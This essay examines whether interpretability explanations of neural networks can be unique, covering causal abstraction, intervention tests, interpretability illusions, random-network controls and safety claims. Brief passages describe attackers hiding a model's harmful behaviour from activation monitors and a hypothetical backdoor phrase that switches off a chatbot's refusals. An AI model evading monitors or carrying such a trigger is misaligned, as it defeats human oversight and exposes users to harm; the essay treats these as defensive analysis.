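A more serious problem for neural networks is that translation can be too easy. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that if two circuits compute the same outputs and each has at least one unused variable, a perfect two-way translation between them exists, no matter how differently they work. The proof works because a single real number can store any quantity of other numbers. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.13 and 0.25 gives 0.1235, from which both can be recovered. One circuit's entire computation can therefore be stored in an unused variable of the other.

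So a translation between two explanations is weak evidence that they are equivalent unless the translation is simple. In the spring example, it is a single multiplication. A translation that has to redo the whole computation does not show that the two explanations are equivalent.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal version of the idea that two descriptions are at different levels. It needs a detailed model, a simpler model, and a mapping that turns states of the detailed one into states of the simpler one. The detailed model could be a network and the simpler one an algorithm. The definition in Sun and Toneva has two conditions:

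- If nobody intervenes, the mapping gives the right value for every variable in the simpler model.
- If somebody changes a variable in the detailed model, applying the mapping afterwards gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the simpler model.

The condition on interventions has a compact form. With D for the detailed model, S for the simpler one, π for the mapping of states and ω for the mapping of interventions:

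$$\pi\big(D \text{ after intervention } i\big) = S \text{ after intervention } \omega(i)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy comes from causal abstraction, but Méloux and colleagues point out that it is less strict. Full causal abstraction has to account for every state of the detailed model and requires a causal reason for leaving out any component.

Causal abstractions can also be stacked. If an algorithm is an abstraction of a circuit, and a shorter description is an abstraction of the algorithm, then the shorter description is an abstraction of the circuit too. Sun and Toneva prove this, and also show that if each step is within some margin of error on the output, the two steps together are within twice that margin. The result is good support for Craver's picture of nested mechanisms, at least when the explanations are accurate, and it gives a way to check whether two explanations at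 different levels belong to the same stack.

Two explanations at the same level are harder. Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Three neurons copy the inputs, and an output neuron adds all three together in one step. Here are two proposed algorithms:

- Add a and b to get a subtotal, then add c.
- Add b and c to get a subtotal, then add a.

Both algorithms are exact causal abstractions of this network. For the "a and b" algorithm, the mapping computes the subtotal from the neurons that hold a and b. With inputs 1, 2 and 4, the subtotal is 3 and the output is 7. Changing the neuron for a from 1 to 5 makes the subtotal 7 and the network's output 11. Setting the subtotal to 7 in the algorithm also gives 11. The same holds for the "b and c" algorithm, using the neurons for b and c. The network's output would match the algorithm's after every possible swap, so each algorithm has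 an IIA of 100 percent.

If we read the algorithms as claims about the order of the steps, they contradict each other. Both are also false, because the network adds everything at once and never stores a subtotal. The tests support two weaker claims, that the output depends on a and b only through their sum and that it depends on b and c only through their sum. These claims are both true and compatible.

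The conflict in this case came from the interpretation added to the explanations, and disappears when each is limited to what the tests established. Some conflicts remain even then, as with the XOR neuron that can pass for an OR gate or an AND gate. Its activation is 0.5 when one input is on and 1 when both are. Suppose we run the network on the input 0, 1 and overwrite the neuron's 0.5 with 1. If the neuron serves as the OR gate in the "not both" recipe, this changes nothing, since OR was already on. If it serves as the AND gate, the output should flip. So at most one of the two explanations is right about what the rest of the network does with that neuron.

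Most of the XOR explanations came from a search for gates consistent with the recorded activations. The search did not include overwriting activations, so some of the explanations would fail that test, which is easy to run. Others would pass, since Méloux and colleagues found perfect mappings for both algorithms they tested with swaps.

### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare explanations at the same level. In their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, within some margin of error. Two algorithms are equivalent if the same networks implement both, so each algorithm explains every network that the other explains.

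To make this precise, one first has to fix an architecture, a margin of error and the kinds of mapping that are allowed. Let I₁ be the set of all implementations of the first algorithm under those rules, and I₂ the same for the second. Let d(F, G) measure how much the internal values of two implementations differ on the inputs of the task. The distance between the algorithms is:

$$d_{\text{interp}} = \max\left(\sup_{F \in I_1}\ \inf_{G \in I_2} d(F,G),\ \ \sup_{G \in I_2}\ \inf_{F \in I_1} d(F,G)\right)$$

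The formula takes the distance from each implementation to its nearest neighbour in the other set, then returns the largest of those distances. (Sup and inf are the largest and smallest values, or the limits the values approach if they never reach them.) If the result is below a chosen tolerance ε, the algorithms are approximately equivalent.

The two adding algorithms fail this test, as long as the allowed mappings are simple. Another network might store a + b in one neuron and carry c separately. The "a and b" algorithm explains that network, but the "b and c" algorithm doesn't, because b has already been mixed with a and nothing in the network holds b + c. So the algorithms are different, although both fit the one-step adder.

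Sun and Toneva describe the non-identifiability found by Méloux and colleagues as an overlap between two sets of implementations, one for each explanation. The explanations are equivalent only if the sets coincide, in which case they are harmless variants. If the sets only overlap, the explanations are different and the network happens to fit both, so one has to examine what each implies about that network.

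The level of description has to be fixed before two explanations are compared. Sun and Toneva show that if any level is allowed, any two models with the same outputs share an explanation, namely "it produces these outputs". Equivalence would then mean only identical behaviour. They accept some non-identifiability to keep the comparison useful, which is close to what pluralists say about levels.

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so the pair devised an approximate test for whether two models share an interpretation. They make variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task, then compare internal activations. If the models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variants than to the other model only about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, congruity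 is 0.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate. This is multiple realizability in the proper sense. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the duplicate-finding ones, so the score also picked up partial similarity.

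On the Mary-and-John task, congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and averaged 0.13 between them. This fits earlier reports that the two families use different circuits. However, two of the Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and the paper has no firm explanation for this.

The permutation result is stronger because the right answers were known. For the language models, the "components that do not matter" were attention heads outside previously published circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found many other circuits for the same task, and a different circuit would leave a different set of heads to alter. The score also indicates whether two models share an interpretation, but not what that interpretation is. The definition covers comparisons between two rival explanations of one model, which an auditor would need, but the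 experiments only compared models with each other.

Similar activations are good evidence of a shared explanation only if the explanations are fairly specific. A vaguer explanation has more implementations, and they differ more from each other. Sun and Toneva call the size of this spread interpretive compression, and their upper bound on the distance between two explanations grows with it.

### When explanations really conflict

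Some pairs of explanations will fail all of these criteria. They are at the same level, no simple translation connects them, and they still disagree when each is cut back to what the tests support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this contrastive underdetermination, where the evidence for one theory supports another equally well, or well enough to leave the choice open. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the entry, distinguishes it from holist underdetermination, where a prediction fails and nobody knows which assumption to blame. Interpretability researchers face both kinds. An example of the second is a swap that gives the wrong output. The proposed algorithm may be wrong, or the researcher may have looked for the right algorithm in the wrong neurons.

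Contrastive underdetermination can be permanent or temporary. It is permanent if the rival theories agree on all possible evidence, as Newton's laws do with and without the claim that the universe is drifting. Stanford's remedy is to drop the claim about drift, because the theory itself implies that there could be no evidence for it. An explanation of the three-number network should likewise leave out the order of addition, since nothing useful is lost by omitting it.

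Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin doubt that theories that fit all of today's evidence equally well will usually continue to do so, because new instruments change what people can observe. They also argue that theories with identical predictions can have unequal support, for example if only one of them follows from a broader theory that has succeeded elsewhere. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) describes the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory as speculation based on a poor account of induction.

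These replies are encouraging for interpretability because its tools are unusually good. Researchers can read every activation, overwrite it, and run the network again as often as they like. If two explanations of a network do equally well on the tests run so far, further tests can often tell them apart.

The temporary kind is therefore the one to worry about, and Stanford argues from history that it is a serious problem in science generally. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, but in each period nobody had yet thought of the later theory. If this keeps happening, today's best theories probably have rivals that nobody has thought of yet. Other philosophers, such as Philip Kitcher, reply that an imaginary rival is no reason to give up a good theory, and that they will consider a rival when somebody produces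 one.

In a toy network, researchers can find rival explanations by brute force. Méloux and colleagues listed all 56 formulas for XOR that a small network could implement under their assumptions. No one has such a list for a language model. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed with copying experiments that apparently rival explanations can describe the same mechanism, but they could test only the explanations they already had.

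This also exposes a weakness in accepting explanations for their empirical adequacy. Critics of van Fraassen pointed out that a theory can fit every observation so far and fail on the next, so believing that it is adequate is also risky. He accepted that risk as smaller than the risk of believing the theory is true, but it is still considerable for a network that will receive new inputs.

Kästner and Crook give an example of how this can go wrong. CLIP is an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. One could explain why it correctly classifies ordinary photographs of apples by saying that it recognizes what apples look like, or that it responds to the concept of an apple in either pictures or writing. Both explanations predict this success. But when researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Reliability testing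 of the ordinary kind had not predicted this error, but it was easy to explain once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

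## What stops pluralism from accepting any explanation at all?

Pluralists accept several explanations of one network, but they still have to reject some, or calling an explanation good would mean nothing. Critics worry that the usual tests rule out too few explanations. If the tests are loose enough, every algorithm fits every network, so a perfect score is no evidence about the network.

Suppose somebody claims that a page of random letters is *Hamlet* in code, and writes the code book after seeing the page. The decoding works perfectly, but only because the play is in the code book. Researchers who look for an algorithm inside a network also need a kind of code book to translate activations into the algorithm's steps.

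### Any algorithm, any network

The simplest swap overwrites one neuron. In practice a step is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first recode a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. This recoding, called an alignment map, has to be reversible. They swap one or more of the recoded numbers, undo the recoding and let the network carry on:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\ \text{with some entries taken from}\ \phi(h')\big)$$

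Here φ is the map, h is the list of activations on the input under test, and h′ is the list on another input. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that does the task, with an IIA of 100 percent. They make five assumptions:

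- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with text.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network gets the task right.

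These assumptions are fairly mild. The paper shows that language models with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the no-information-lost assumption, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because the activations still identify the input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's step and store it in one entry, keeping everything else in the spare entries. After a swap, the reversed map turns the altered list back into activations. Some activation always produces the output the algorithm requires, so the reversed map returns that one. In effect, the map runs the algorithm and the network only produces the output.

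Under the theorem, a multiplication algorithm can't fit a network that adds, because the algorithm and the network have to agree on ordinary inputs. But both XOR algorithms would fit any XOR network that meets the theorem's assumptions, so fit alone doesn't distinguish them.

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, and Sutter and colleagues describe the one in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. So they also trained maps on real networks, starting with a small one that compares two pairs of items and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear maps, the natural algorithm (compare each pair, then compare the results) fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer, so the difference that had seemed to show where the network does its computation disappeared. The most complex map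 reached an IIA above 80 percent even on untrained networks with random weights.

The language models gave a starker result. The group used four Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task, with an algorithm that checks the order of the names and then picks one. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. Yet non-linear maps achieved a perfect IIA on all four before any training. (The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task. They are purely experimental.)

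The group failed to fit one algorithm to the network. That algorithm copies the first of the four items and then computes the answer in one step, and its IIA stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. The group suspects that its maps were too small, so the algorithm may still fit under a larger map than the group could train.

### What linear maps restore

Limiting the maps to linear ones restores much of the contrast between models that have learned the task and models that haven't. In the largest of the four Pythia models, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress during training and came close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly throughout, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000.

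Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say they can't justify that choice formally. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned some of the task. They could also miss anything a network stores in a non-linear form. Earlier researchers found days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, for example, and numbers along a helix. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps rest on an unproven assumption about how networks store information, unrestricted maps fit everything, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing a restriction in between. The researchers recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow.

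### A pathway that normally does nothing

Even a linear map can give a perfect score for a doubtful reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden neurons that copies a number. For an input x, the neurons have the values x, 0 and x. The output ignores the first neuron, doubles the second and adds the third:

$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

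In an ordinary run, only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first is disconnected from it. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if it changed.

When the network runs on 1, its three neurons hold 1, 0 and 1. We then replace the sum of the first two with their sum from a run on 5, leaving their difference alone. The sum has to be 5 and the difference 1, so the neurons become 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. This would work for any pair of numbers, so the claim "the first two neurons carry the input to the output" has an IIA of 100 percent. But the swap took information from the first neuron, which can't affect the output, and used it to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

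Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report one in GPT-2. On the Mary-and-John task, they used a trained search to find a single direction that carries the order of the names. They ran it in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights, and swapped activations along what was left. Removing that part should make little difference if the direction is genuine.

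| Place and direction | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer, full direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP layer, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, full direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, while the MLP direction lost most of it. Swapping the MLP layer's entire activation, instead of one direction, slightly strengthened the right answer, which also suggests the layer does not normally carry this signal.

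### Was it an illusion?

Some of the researchers who developed this search method disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They see these effects as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should find. They judge an explanation by how well it lets somebody control the model through interventions. If every swap has the predicted effect, they consider the explanation faithful for that set of swaps, even if the pathway is normally inactive. They describe the copying network as having more than one correct abstraction, just as x − x + x has two terms that each copy x.

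They also argue that the diagnostic rejects good explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third neuron is a genuine carrier. But removing the ignored part of that neuron's direction and swapping along the rest moved the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it uses the leftover part at its original short length, while Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length one. If we stretch the leftover part to that length, the output does reach 5. However, the same is then true of the suspicious direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both candidates leave the same remainder. The diagnostic therefore can't separate them here. That is a fair criticism of it, though not quite the one in the reply. The problem is less severe in GPT-2's MLP layer, where hundreds of directions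 affect the output.

On GPT-2, the two sides disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues say the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent right, and they call that a failure to find anything. Their own work on a larger model reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of around 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so one that regularly moves the model's preference halfway is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. The MLP direction fails both standards as an account of how GPT-2 does the task.

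They give different results for the copying network. The control standard permits the explanation that uses the first two neurons, because every swap gives the predicted output. That is good enough for somebody who only wants to set the output. But if an engineer believes the explanation and deletes those two neurons to stop the copying, the network will go on copying as before through the third neuron.

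Makelov and colleagues would permit only pathways that carry the signal in ordinary runs. This rule guards against the engineer's mistake, but it requires more evidence, usually including some prior knowledge of the circuit. The result also depends on which inputs count as ordinary, since a pathway that is dormant on one set of prompts may be active on another. The rule also assumes that neurons are the right units. Makelov and colleagues note that the suspicious direction and the genuine one swap roles if we describe the copying network in rotated coordinates. They think this matters less in a real model, where the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

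Neuroscientists have met the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which silencing one brain region immediately stopped the birds from singing, while permanent damage to it disrupted the song only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along. The region was causally relevant, but the experiment didn't reveal its role. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the operation a component is supposed to perform, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. Predicting what should stay unchanged would have helped with the copying network, where the faulty explanation implies that deleting the third neuron is harmless.

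### Comparing with random networks

A pluralist can use stricter tests without asking for a unique explanation. The easiest way is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

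The paper reproduces this with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Parts of the random network still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) did better than guessing. A standard correction for the number of tests removes the correlations. A harder problem is that random networks can also give results far better than chance, because even random layers pass on information about the words.

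The remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to a batch of randomized copies, then computes:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks tried}}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With the eight-layer maps of Sutter and colleagues, random networks would tie with a trained one at 100 percent, so p would be 1.

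In the paper's trials, with 100 random copies, probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing at every layer of the real BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. A third trial used place names in a small Pythia model and randomized everything except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and only the later layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

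Comparing results with those from a random network rules out explanations that the method would have produced anyway. Failing this test doesn't show that the information is missing. BERT's early layers, for example, do contain information about parts of speech, but the words already carry it, so finding it there doesn't show that the network computed it. The choice of control also matters, because a comparison with fully random weights tests something different from a comparison with random layers on top of trained embeddings, or with a half-trained copy of the model. If two incompatible explanations both do better than the random networks, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

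The larger proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to score an explanation e by its average error over a stated set of questions:

$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ predicts}\big)$$

D measures how far apart the two answers are. If the questions are swaps and D is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, L is 1 minus the IIA. Researchers can choose questions that suit their purpose, but after that it is a matter of fact which explanations have the lowest error. If several tie, the paper's method calls for reporting all of them, along with the uncertainty in the scores. These rules limit which explanations pluralism accepts. They can't stop somebody from picking questions that favour an explanation they already prefer, but that choice would at least be visible to others.

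### New interventions

Sutter and colleagues found another way to detect a bad map. Their maps had passed on new test sentences with familiar names, but when they trained and tested the maps on separate sets of names, the IIA on the new names was low. A map that captured how the model handles word order should work equally well whether the name is Mary or Juana, so the failure suggests that the maps had memorized something about the training names.

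New kinds of intervention can also rule out explanations that passed the old ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny system that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs A OR B. A circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. These mirror-image explanations are equally simple, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between them. But if A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the real system outputs 1 and the circuit with only B outputs 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when B is set to 1 instead, which leaves only the explanation that includes both pathways.

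Hu and colleagues report a similar experiment on mice. Each half of the brain has an area that is active while the animal prepares a movement. The activity might depend on one half alone, each half might sustain it independently, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the preparation period ended. So either half could sustain the preparation, and the connection between them let one restore the other. Recordings from undisturbed mice would not have shown this as clearly, however many were made.

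Held-out interventions therefore rule out maps that memorize and explanations that omit a pathway, but only if the set tested includes interventions that expose those faults. Such interventions are easy to identify in the two-node system. In a large model, backup pathways may work only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal them is an open problem.

### Simplicity

An obvious answer to the triviality theorem is to prefer simpler explanations. If we count the alignment map as part of the explanation, "the random network solves the task, given this eight-layer network to translate it" is a bad explanation, because most of the computation happens in the translation. An older debate about probes raised the same issue, since a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself. Researchers proposed several ways to penalize complicated probes, but according to Sutter and colleagues,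 they never settled how to trade off accuracy against complexity.

Simplicity is a weaker guide for choosing among reasonable explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits were both faithful and minimal in the toy networks Méloux and colleagues studied.

Which recipe is simpler also depends on what we count as one gate. If AND, OR and NOT are one gate each, the "not both" recipe for XOR needs four gates and the "one alone" recipe needs five. If "and not" counts as a single gate, both need three. Even when one recipe is clearly simpler, its simplicity is a poor reason to think a particular network uses it, since training rewards correct answers whether or not the method is simple.

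### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have a longer list of criteria for judging explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply it to interpretability, beginning with a real dispute. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

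Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation, at minimum, to be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make predictions that could turn out false. They want explanations to be explanatorily faithful, meaning that they correspond to the model's internals and don't just sound plausible. Matching the model's outputs is therefore not enough. The two-neuron account of the copying network would presumably fail, since in an ordinary run no signal passes along the chain it describes.

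They then compare the surviving explanations by their virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is how well an explanation fits the data its author had, and fruitfulness is how well it fits data that arrived later. Co-explanation is how much better an explanation accounts for the observations together than one at a time. An explanation also does better if it appeals to general laws about neural networks. Simplicity can be measured by the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently.

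A less familiar virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation is easy to vary if its author can rescue it from any awkward result with a small amendment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this precise with a score:

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. For example, suppose somebody claims that a circuit copies only rare words, then finds it copying common ones and adds a list of exceptions. Each exception improves the fit but makes the explanation longer. Deleting "only rare" and the list would shorten the explanation without worsening the fit. That edit would raise the score, so the claim is not hard to vary.

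This condition rules out explanations that depend on added exceptions, but it compares an explanation only with close variants of itself, so two very different explanations can both satisfy it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but these can conflict. A short account of a circuit may predict its behaviour on new inputs slightly less accurately than a long one, and someone then has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra length.

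## Why would a safety claim need the one true mechanism?

Stricter tests and a preference for simple explanations rule out many candidates, but they often leave more than one. Some people who want to use interpretability for safety think that any number above one is too many. This is the uniqueness requirement, the claim that a safety use of interpretability works only if researchers have found the one true mechanism. The argument for it has four steps:

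1. A safety claim is about situations that nobody has tested.
2. Rival explanations can agree on every test and still disagree about those situations.
3. Evidence that fits all the rivals equally well can't show which of them is right about those situations.
4. So the evidence can't support a safety claim until only one explanation is left.

For example, suppose two engineers explain why a lift has never fallen. One credits a strong cable, and the other credits a strong cable and an emergency brake. Both explanations fit every journey so far, but passengers care about what would happen if the cable snapped, and the explanations imply different outcomes.

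The first three steps have good support. The trouble is with the last one, which doesn't follow from them.

### Beyond the tested inputs

If safety depended only on situations we had already tested, we could check a model's outputs and would have little reason to look inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* asks whether we would need mechanistic understanding if we could guarantee safety another way. It leaves the long-term answer open, but expects mechanistic work to remain indispensable for now, partly because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss.

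*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, describes the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", showing whether models that seem safe in training will be safe in use. That would work only if the analysis still held for inputs unlike the ones used to develop it. The paper reports two encouraging signs, though Anthropic's researchers warned against inferring much from either. Features that a sparse autoencoder learned from text alone also responded to images, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded to both discussions of them and code containing them.

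There is also evidence that explanations can fail just outside the usual tests. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang and Geng, 2026) examined several circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, one built by hand and the rest found by automated methods. The circuits matched GPT-2's answer on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. Anyone who used these circuits to predict GPT-2's mistakes would miss most of them.

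Zhang and Geng could fix much of the problem. In one case, they put back attention heads that the circuit had left out, and agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. So the circuits had looked equally good only because nobody had scored them on mistakes.

### What critics of non-identifiability fear

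*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces three practical problems to non-identifiability:

- **Poor generalization.** Explanations that fit the same data can diverge without limit on new data, and the choice between them then depends on assumptions that researchers rarely check.
- **Sensitivity to design choices.** The fitting explanations are like points on a plateau, all at the same height. Where a climber arrives depends on where she started, and similarly, the explanation that a researcher finds depends on the dataset, the search method and its settings.
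- **False discoveries.** The more explanations a method allows, the more likely it is that a spurious one will fit by chance.

Researchers can make explanations less sensitive to design choices without finding a unique one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that leaves out components whose place in a circuit is unstable, and proves that the remaining circuit would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. But a stable circuit can still be one of several valid explanations, and *Certified Circuits* warns against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model.

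More demanding tests help, but they can also reveal new ambiguities. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series on choosing between circuits in a toy network, reports that counterfactual tests did more to distinguish the circuits than observation or intervention alone. The tests then exposed a new layer of non-identifiability in the connections between components.

Other writers on AI safety are deeply concerned by the multiple realizability of neural computation in itself. If a network can do the same harmful thing through many different patterns of activation, it may switch from a pattern researchers have described to one they haven't. Part of the evidence is that attackers have preserved a model's harmful behaviour while making its activations look harmless to monitors. These writers see multiple realizability as a limit on explaining networks by their causal parts, and doubt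 that better tools will remove it.

But this worry is a poor argument for requiring a unique explanation. If a network can switch mechanisms, even a unique and correct explanation of the one it used during testing would not be enough. An auditor would need a claim that covers the other mechanisms too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't accept the uniqueness requirement either, and treats explanations as useful models for prediction and control.

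### Claims that hold under every fitting explanation

If a detective has narrowed a murder down to two suspects and both are left-handed, she can conclude that the murderer is left-handed without knowing which of them did it. Her evidence fits two explanations, but they agree on this point.

The argument for the uniqueness requirement shows that rival explanations of a network can imply different behavior in untested situations. But it would follow that a safety claim needs the one true explanation only if the rivals always had different implications for that claim. If the claim is true under every explanation that fits, it doesn't matter which of them is right.

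*Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), a paper on evaluating the reasoning of language models, gives a precise version. Let h and h′ be two hypotheses about a system, and let τ be the quantity that somebody wants to know, such as how often the system causes harm. The theorem covers a finite set of hypotheses, and holds that the tests identify τ exactly when

$$\tau(h) \neq \tau(h') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some permitted test separates } h \text{ from } h'$$

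for every pair of hypotheses. The proof is short. If no test separates two hypotheses, any method of estimating τ has to give the same answer for both. If τ differs between them, that answer is wrong for at least one. And if every pair with different values of τ can be told apart, then all the hypotheses that survive the tests have the same value, so we can read it off any of them.

This is a weaker requirement than full identifiability, which requires the tests to pick out a single hypothesis. But here too, if the tests don't identify τ, more data from the same tests won't help, and only a wider range of tests can.

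### An example with three explanations

Imagine a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make poisons. Researchers find that a component, R, produces the refusals. Three explanations fit all their tests:

- **Topic-first.** The model checks whether the message is about poison, then whether the user wants instructions. If both are true, it activates R.
- **Request-first.** The model makes the same two checks in the opposite order.
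- **Password.** The model works as in the topic-first explanation, but a certain phrase in the message switches R off. No test included the phrase.

| | Topic-first | Request-first | Password |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disabling R would stop the refusals" | True | True | True |
| "The model refuses every request for poison instructions" | True | True | False |
| Share of inputs that lead to harm | 0 | 0 | Up to 0.001 |

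The claim about disabling R is true under all three explanations. It's useful for safety because it means anyone who can edit the model can remove its refusals, so the company should guard the weights. The company can act on the claim without finding out which explanation is right.

The claim that the model always refuses is false under the password explanation, so the tests don't support it. But they still tell us something. Suppose the phrase occurs in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, and all three explanations agree that inputs without it do no harm. Then:

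$$\text{harm rate} = 0.001 \times h + 0.999 \times 0, \qquad 0 \le h \le 1$$

Among inputs containing the phrase, h is the share that lead to harm. Nobody has tested any of these inputs, so h could be anything from 0 to 1, which puts the harm rate between 0 and 0.001.

Statisticians call this partial identification, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. The standard example is a survey that some people don't answer. If 90 out of 100 people reply and 45 of them say yes, then between 45 and 55 of the 100 would say yes. Asking the same 90 people again would not narrow the range. The statistician has to reach some of the other ten or make an assumption about them.

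In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how narrow a range the evidence can support. Suppose two mechanisms produce identical data but differ by D in some quantity. Any method whose 95 percent intervals are valid for both must produce intervals at least 0.9 × D wide on average, no matter how much data it uses. Their proof concerns a particular measure of how integrated a system is, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that measure. In the poison example, D is 0.001, so valid intervals must be at least 0.0009 wide on average.

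Whether a harm rate of up to 0.001 is acceptable depends on the harm. A chatbot that receives a million inputs a day could give up to 1,000 harmful answers a day. That might be tolerable if the answers were rude, but certainly not if they were recipes for poison. The range assumes that the phrase occurs as often as it does in ordinary use. An attacker who knew the phrase could put it in every message, and the harm rate for those messages could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

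### How much uniqueness a task needs

The reply also explains why different uses of interpretability need different amounts of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe identifiability as narrowing the options down to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't separate. How small the set has to be depends on the task:

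- A yes-or-no classifier only needs a description of the activations that keeps the two groups separable by a straight boundary. Stretching or rotating the description does no harm.
- Steering means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction to change what it does. It may only require knowing which group of directions belongs to a concept.
- Editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual directions, since changing a mixture of them would alter other things too.

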